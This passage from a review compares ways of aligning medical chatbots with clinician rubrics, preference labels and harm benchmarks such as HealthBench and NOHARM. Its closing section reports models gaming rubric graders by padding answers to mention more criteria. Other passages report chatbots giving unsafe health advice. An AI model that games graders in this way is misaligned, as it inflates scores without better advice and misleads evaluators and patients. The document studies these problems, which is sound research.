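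The two results are compatible, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model scores higher. DPO can keep widening the gap between scores on questions the model already gets right without correcting many of the others. Rahman and colleagues conclude that DPO sharpened distinctions the model could already make but added little missing knowledge. Larger models start with more medical knowledge, so DPO may help them more, as it seemed to on Savage and colleagues' exam questions.

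## Training and testing with criteria written by clinicians

A vote or a preference label records which answer someone preferred but not why. Clinicians can supply the reasons by writing a rubric for each question that lists what a good answer should and shouldn't do and gives points for each item. A language model then scores answers against the rubric, and training rewards high scores.

Here is an invented rubric for the toe thread, applied to the doctor's reply and the friendly user's:

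| Criterion | Points | Doctor (score of 12 on Reddit) | Friendly user (score of 47) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says that someone should examine the toe today | +10 | 10 | 0 |
| Tells him not to remove the splinter himself | +6 | 6 | 0 |
| Connects the urgency to his diabetes | +5 | 5 | 0 |
| Lists signs that would make it an emergency | +5 | 0 | 0 |
| Acknowledges his pain or worry | +2 | 0 | 2 |
| Explains how to remove the splinter | −6 | 0 | −6 |
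| Recommends soaking the foot | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Total | | 21 | −8 |

An answer can earn at most 28 points, so the doctor's reply scores 75% and the more popular reply scores −29%. The rubric also shows how to improve the doctor's reply by adding warning signs and a kind sentence. It can give low scores to two answers that are both dangerous, whereas a reward model trained on preference pairs learns only which of the two is better.

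The result depends on the weights. Suppose a model writes a third answer that meets all five positive criteria and then explains how to remove the splinter anyway, much as GPT-5 did with a similar question in MedRedFlag. After a 6-point penalty for that explanation, it would score 22 points, or 79%, which is higher than the doctor's answer. If the clinician had set the penalty at 8 points, it would score 20, which is lower than the doctor's answer.

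### What physicians made of users' labels

*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started with 103,575 questions people had asked chatbots, each with two models' answers and a label for the preferred one. Most came from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, and none from a medical forum. GPT-5.1 picked out 7,034 medical questions, and three physicians relabeled each pair of answers.

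The physicians were unanimous on 55.2% of the pairs and split two to one on the rest. The researchers measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often the raters agreed and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. The physicians' kappa was 0.47 (0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement), which researchers usually call moderate.

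The 60–64% match between individual physicians and the original users' labels sounds low, but physicians didn't match one another very often either. When all three agree, every pair of physicians agrees, and in a two-to-one split, one pair out of three does. Two physicians therefore agreed on about

$$0.552 + \frac{0.448}{3} \approx 0.70$$

or 70% of the questions. If guessing would give 50%, another physician's label was about 20 points better than guessing and a user's label was 10 to 14 points better. By this rough measure, the users' labels carried at least half as much information about a physician's choice as a second physician's label did. (With only two possible labels, 70% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.40. The reported 0.47 suggests that physicians could also call a tie, in which case guessing would do slightly worse than 50%.)

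This result mildly supports using lay preferences, but it may not carry over to forum replies because these labels compare chatbots' answers with each other.

### Turning corrections into principles

Lyu and colleagues took the majority's choice as the preferred answer and had GPT-5.1 draft a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria to explain that choice. One physician marked mistakes and gaps in the draft, and another checked the changes. A rubric passed only if both physicians agreed. Three-quarters of the rubrics passed in the first round, and the rest passed by the third.

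To avoid repeating this for every new question, the researchers condensed the rubrics into 119 reusable principles. They sorted the criteria by the urgency of the question, the kind of uncertainty involved, the user's expertise and the type of task. GPT-5.1 then summarized similar criteria, and physicians edited the summaries.

Given a new question, GPT-5.1 classifies it, looks up the matching principles, of which there are about 23 on average, and writes a rubric from them. It might classify the toe question as coming from a layperson and involving uncertainty that only a physical examination can resolve. Under one principle for that kind of uncertainty, a reply should admit the limits of remote advice, avoid a definite diagnosis and name a suitable clinician or test. The doctor's reply would therefore score higher on the resulting rubric than the one suggesting tweezers.

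This method let the researchers add 16,872 questions without more work from doctors. Some were patients' questions from ChatDoctor, a collection taken from consultation sites. The researchers did not use the doctors' replies.

They trained the model with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. For each question, the model writes eight answers, and a second model, Qwen3-32B, scores them against the rubric. GRPO compares each answer's reward $R_i$ with the group's average $\mu$, in units of the group's standard deviation $\sigma$:

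$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

As with GEM, training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. If seven of the eight answers to the toe question recommend tweezers and score −29%, and one recommends urgent care and scores 75%, the urgent care answer has an $A_i$ of about +2.5 and each of the others has −0.35.

These are the results for a model with 4 billion parameters. HealthBench is OpenAI's test of health advice, with rubrics written by physicians, and HealthBench Hard is its hardest part. The last column comes from another medical test, LLMEval-Med.

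| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 40.6 | 5.2 | 66.1 |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 85.3 |
| Drafts corrected by physicians | 51.0 | 22.9 | 81.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, same questions | 51.1 | 24.4 | 80.7 |
| Rubrics from principles, more questions | 52.9 | 27.2 | 87.2 |

The physicians' corrections added 4.1 points on HealthBench but only 1.7 on its hard subset, and the safety score fell by 3.6 points. Most of the improvement came from GPT-5.1's drafts. But GPT-5.1 wrote those drafts knowing which answer the physicians preferred, so the comparison measures only the value of their editing, not the full value of involving them.

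Imitation had produced most of the improvement in several of the forum experiments, but it did badly in this setting. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues trained the same model to imitate 9,000 answers that GPT-5.1 had written to satisfy HealthBench rubrics. The trained model's score rose from 41% to about 52% on the questions it had trained on, but showed no lasting improvement on new ones.

The study doesn't include a model trained on the original users' labels. The researchers had labels from both physicians and users for the same 7,034 pairs, so training a separate model on each set with DPO would have shown directly how much better physicians' preferences are for training than lay users' preferences.

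### A veto for dangerous advice

In the toe example, an answer could make up for dangerous instructions by doing everything else well. *ProMedical* (Geng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) prevents this with a safety veto. It divides each rubric into proficiency (the essential medical content), excellence (extras such as empathy) and safety. Of two answers, the one with fewer safety violations wins. Proficiency matters only if the answers tie on safety, and excellence only if they tie on both.

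For reinforcement learning, they combine the three parts into one reward:

$$r = \text{clip}(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\ 0,\ 1+\beta) - \lambda S_3$$

$S_1$ is the proficiency score from 0 to 1, $S_2$ counts the extras, and $S_3$ counts the safety violations. The clip function keeps the positive part between 0 and $1+\beta$. Because $\lambda$ is at least $1+\beta$, a single violation is enough to cancel the positive part of any answer's score.

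Suppose that $\alpha$ is 0.1, $\beta$ is 0.2 and $\lambda$ is 1.2, and that the first four criteria in the toe rubric measure proficiency. The doctor's reply earns 21 of the 26 points for those criteria, for a reward of 0.81. The answer that does everything right and then explains how to use the tweezers gets 1 + 0.1 − 1.2, or −0.1. It now scores lower than the doctor's reply, whatever the penalty in the original rubric.

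A veto works only if the grader detects the violation. In the project's own test, the reward model detected 86.8% of violations and GPT-5 detected 73.9%.

The training questions came from nine medical datasets, including exam questions and ChatDoctor's consultation messages. Geng and colleagues kept only questions that another model rated at least 5 out of 10 for difficulty. They replaced the original answers with new ones from three language models, partly because online medical dialogues are often brief and lack explicit reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the rubrics, using examples that medical professionals had corrected. GPT-4.1 then judged the answers on each criterion, and its judgments matched the experts' 93.2% of the time. The reward model learned from one criterion at a time, much as ALFA used six separate qualities.

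According to the paper's abstract, ProMedical raised the overall accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 22.3% and its safety compliance by 21.7%. These figures match the finished reward model's lead over untrained Qwen3-8B at judging existing answers, where it scored 86.6% against 64.3% overall and 87.4% against 65.6% for safety. They therefore appear to show that the reward model judges answers better, not that the trained chatbot gives safer advice.

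The gain over ordinary preference training is easier to judge from a comparison on an existing dataset, UltraMedical-Preference. Qwen3-8B scored 80.5 when trained on the original labels and 81.9 with labels derived from ProMedical's rubrics. Splitting the labels by criterion raised the score to 83.6. The researchers also report that, on HealthBench, the chatbot they trained with their reward model beat one trained on ordinary preference data.

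### Criteria from language models

In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) have language models write the criteria without clinicians. Three models from different companies each propose 20 to 30 criteria for a question. A fourth model groups the ones that mean the same thing and keeps only those that all three proposed. Two medical experts reviewed the criteria for 17 questions and rated 99.3% of them clinically relevant, compared with about 86% of those written by a single model.

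ConRub-Med also changes the scoring. An answer scores +1 for each criterion it gets right, 0 for each one it leaves out and −1 for each one it gets wrong. For the criterion that someone should examine the toe today, a reply that doesn't mention medical care would get 0, and one that says he doesn't need a doctor would get −1. Ordinary yes-or-no grading would give both replies the same score.

When all eight answers to a question earn the same reward, GRPO gets no training signal from that question. In these cases, the researchers have a judge compare the answers in pairs. They show the judge each pair in both orders and count a preference only if the judge prefers the same answer both times.

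Training on 5,166 questions from existing rubric datasets raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on HealthBench Hard from 6.3 to 39.0. A comparison model that used the same rubrics and rewards, but added DPO only for tied answers, reached 17.5. A version that did nothing about ties scored 36.4, so adding DPO in this way seems to have lowered the score. This comparison doesn't test DPO on ordinary preference pairs, which might do better.

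The three projects differ in how much clinicians contribute:

| | ClinAlign | ProMedical | ConRub-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Chatbot users, then consultation sites and health websites | Nine datasets, one from consultation sites | Existing rubric datasets |
| Who writes the criteria | GPT-5.1, with physicians correcting every rubric at first | Gemini 3 Pro, with professionals correcting samples | Three language models |
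| Who scores answers during training | Qwen3-32B | A reward model trained for the purpose | Qwen3-32B |

None of them used forum votes, and a model did the scoring in all three.

### Tests with physicians' rubrics

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, has 5,000 conversations with lay users and clinicians. According to *TheraAgent* (2026), 262 physicians who had practiced in 60 countries contributed to it over a year. GPT-4.1 grades each answer, and the score is the points earned divided by the maximum possible, as in the toe example.

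These are some of the published scores:

| Model | Date | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 32 | – | The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* |
| o3 | April 2025 | 60 | 31.6 | Lyu and colleagues |
| GPT-5 Mini | August 2025 | – | 37.7 | Zhu and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | – | 10.6 | Zhu and colleagues |
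| ClinAlign, 30 billion parameters | February 2026 | 59.5 | 33.4 | Lyu and colleagues |
| ConRub-Med, 4 billion parameters | August 2026 | – | 39.0 | Zhu and colleagues |

OpenAI has since added *HealthBench Professional*, which tests models on tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT, such as writing notes and reviewing research. It is therefore less relevant to forum questions than the original *HealthBench*.

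OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (June 2026) compared GPT-5.5 Instant's replies to typical health conversations with replies by physicians who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians rated the model's replies higher on every criterion and found that the model missed fewer warning signs and fewer necessary referrals. This answers the objection that forum doctors lose to chatbots only because they are in a hurry, although OpenAI was testing its own product.

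### Counting harm from what an answer leaves out

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) measures potential harm directly. Its test, NOHARM, has 100 cases based on messages that doctors sent to specialists at Stanford, plus 1,000 variants. Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a blood test or sending the patient to an emergency department, from 1 (harmful) to 9 (essential). A model makes an error of commission if it recommends an action rated 3 or lower, and an error of omission if it leaves out one rated 7 or higher. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action considered it severe.

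In the toe thread, the friendly reply makes both kinds of error, because it recommends the tweezers and leaves out urgent care. A reply that just wished the man well would make only the second error.

In the 2026 results, 20 recent language models and four clinical search tools made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The search tools, which base their answers on medical sources, had the lowest rates. More than 80% of the potentially severe errors were omissions. Doing nothing would have been a potentially severe error in 37% of cases, so every system was safer than no advice.

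The grader often counts an action as missing if the answer only implies it. The physicians also rated answers as if each should be a complete consultation. A forum doctor's two-line reply would score badly by that standard even if it gave the one instruction that mattered, and so might a model that learned to write like a forum doctor.

*IatroBench* (2026) also found that omissions were the larger problem. GPT-5.2's average harm score was 1.13 for what it left out and 0.09 for what it said. All six models tested caused some harm by omission, though one of them, Claude Opus, was also the judge.

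The HealthAdvice study used questions much closer to a forum's. For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, physicians reviewed four chatbots' answers to 222 questions based on common online searches, such as "How do you treat a baby with a high fever?" The answers date from late 2024:

| Chatbot | Problematic | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.6% | 5.0% |
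| GPT-4o | 31.5% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3 | 43.2% | 13.1% |

Gemini 1.5 Flash had problems in 27.5% of its answers. The most common problem across the four chatbots was failing to ask for important information. For example, GPT-4o recommended water for a constipated baby without asking the baby's age, though water can be fatal for an infant under six months old. Only one physician judged the answers to each question, so some ratings might change with a second opinion. But that physician judged all four chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which, so the comparison between them is fairly reliable.

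No published study appears to have tested a model trained on medical forum votes on HealthBench, NOHARM or HealthAdvice. The closest comparison is ClinAlign's larger model, which was trained partly on questions from consultation sites and scored 59.5 on HealthBench.

### The price of physicians' time

ClinAlign's 111 physicians worked 632 hours at $24 an hour, which cost $15,173. That is $2.16 and a little over five minutes per question. If that time covers three preference labels and at least two rubric reviews, each task took about a minute, which is little time to compare two detailed medical answers.

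At the same rate, labels and rubrics for all 7,219 r/AskDocs pairs in SHP would cost about $15,600. At $150 an hour, they would cost about $97,000. That is a lot for a small research group but not for a company that sells a health chatbot. OpenAI's physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses.

Using language models instead of physicians is one way to reduce the cost of annotation. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) proposes panels of models to grade harm, because having physicians annotate every case, as they did for NOHARM, is hard to scale. The models on a panel might all miss the same kinds of harm that a physician would notice.

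Paying more physicians wouldn't remove their disagreements. In ClinAlign, on nearly 45% of the pairs, one physician in three rejected the final label. Physicians seem to agree more easily on specific criteria than on overall preferences. When they checked which of NOHARM's listed actions an answer contained, their kappa was 0.78, and the automatic grader agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another. But checking whether an answer mentions urgent care is easier than deciding whether the patient needs it. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their method is harder to apply where medical guidelines are unclear.

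### Mistakes that nobody wrote down

The HealthAdvice researchers object that HealthBench penalizes only the unsafe advice that clinicians listed for each question, even though there are endless ways to give bad advice. Under the toe rubric, for example, an answer could meet all five positive criteria, tell the man to stop taking his insulin until the appointment, and still score 100%.

NOHARM tried to anticipate more mistakes by asking eight language models for good and bad recommendations in each case. ConRub-Med adds two general criteria to every rubric, one for factual correctness and one for appropriateness. These could catch the insulin advice, but only if the grader recognizes the danger without a specific criterion. Clinicians could also rate the safety of the whole answer, as they did in *Preferred, Not Safer*, which would let them object to something no one had listed.

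### Learning to please the grader

A model can also raise its score without giving better advice. In ConRub-Med, yes-or-no grading produced higher rewards during training than three-level grading, but lower average scores on medical tests afterward. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the models padded their answers to mention more of the criteria, since wrong statements didn't lower their scores. Subtracting points for errors made padding less rewarding, and the final model wrote the shortest answers of the versions compared.

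Even that model's score probably overstates the quality of its advice. With only 4 billion parameters, it scored 39.0 on HealthBench Hard, compared with 10.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Claude got 79.8% on a set of medical entrance exam questions, and the small model got 59.1%. Exams don't measure the quality of advice, and the small model may be better at covering what a patient needs to know, but it seems unlikely to be nearly four times as good at giving health advice. Part of its lead probably comes from being trained on rubrics and then tested on a benchmark that is also graded with rubrics.

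Keeping some test questions private can reveal memorization. When Wu and colleagues trained a small model on NOHARM's public cases, it scored almost perfectly on those but not on the private ones. Private questions can't reveal whether a model has learned what graders like, because that would raise its scores on new questions too. To detect this, clinicians working without a rubric would need to compare the model's answers from before and after training. Neither ClinAlign nor ConRub-Med reports such a comparison.
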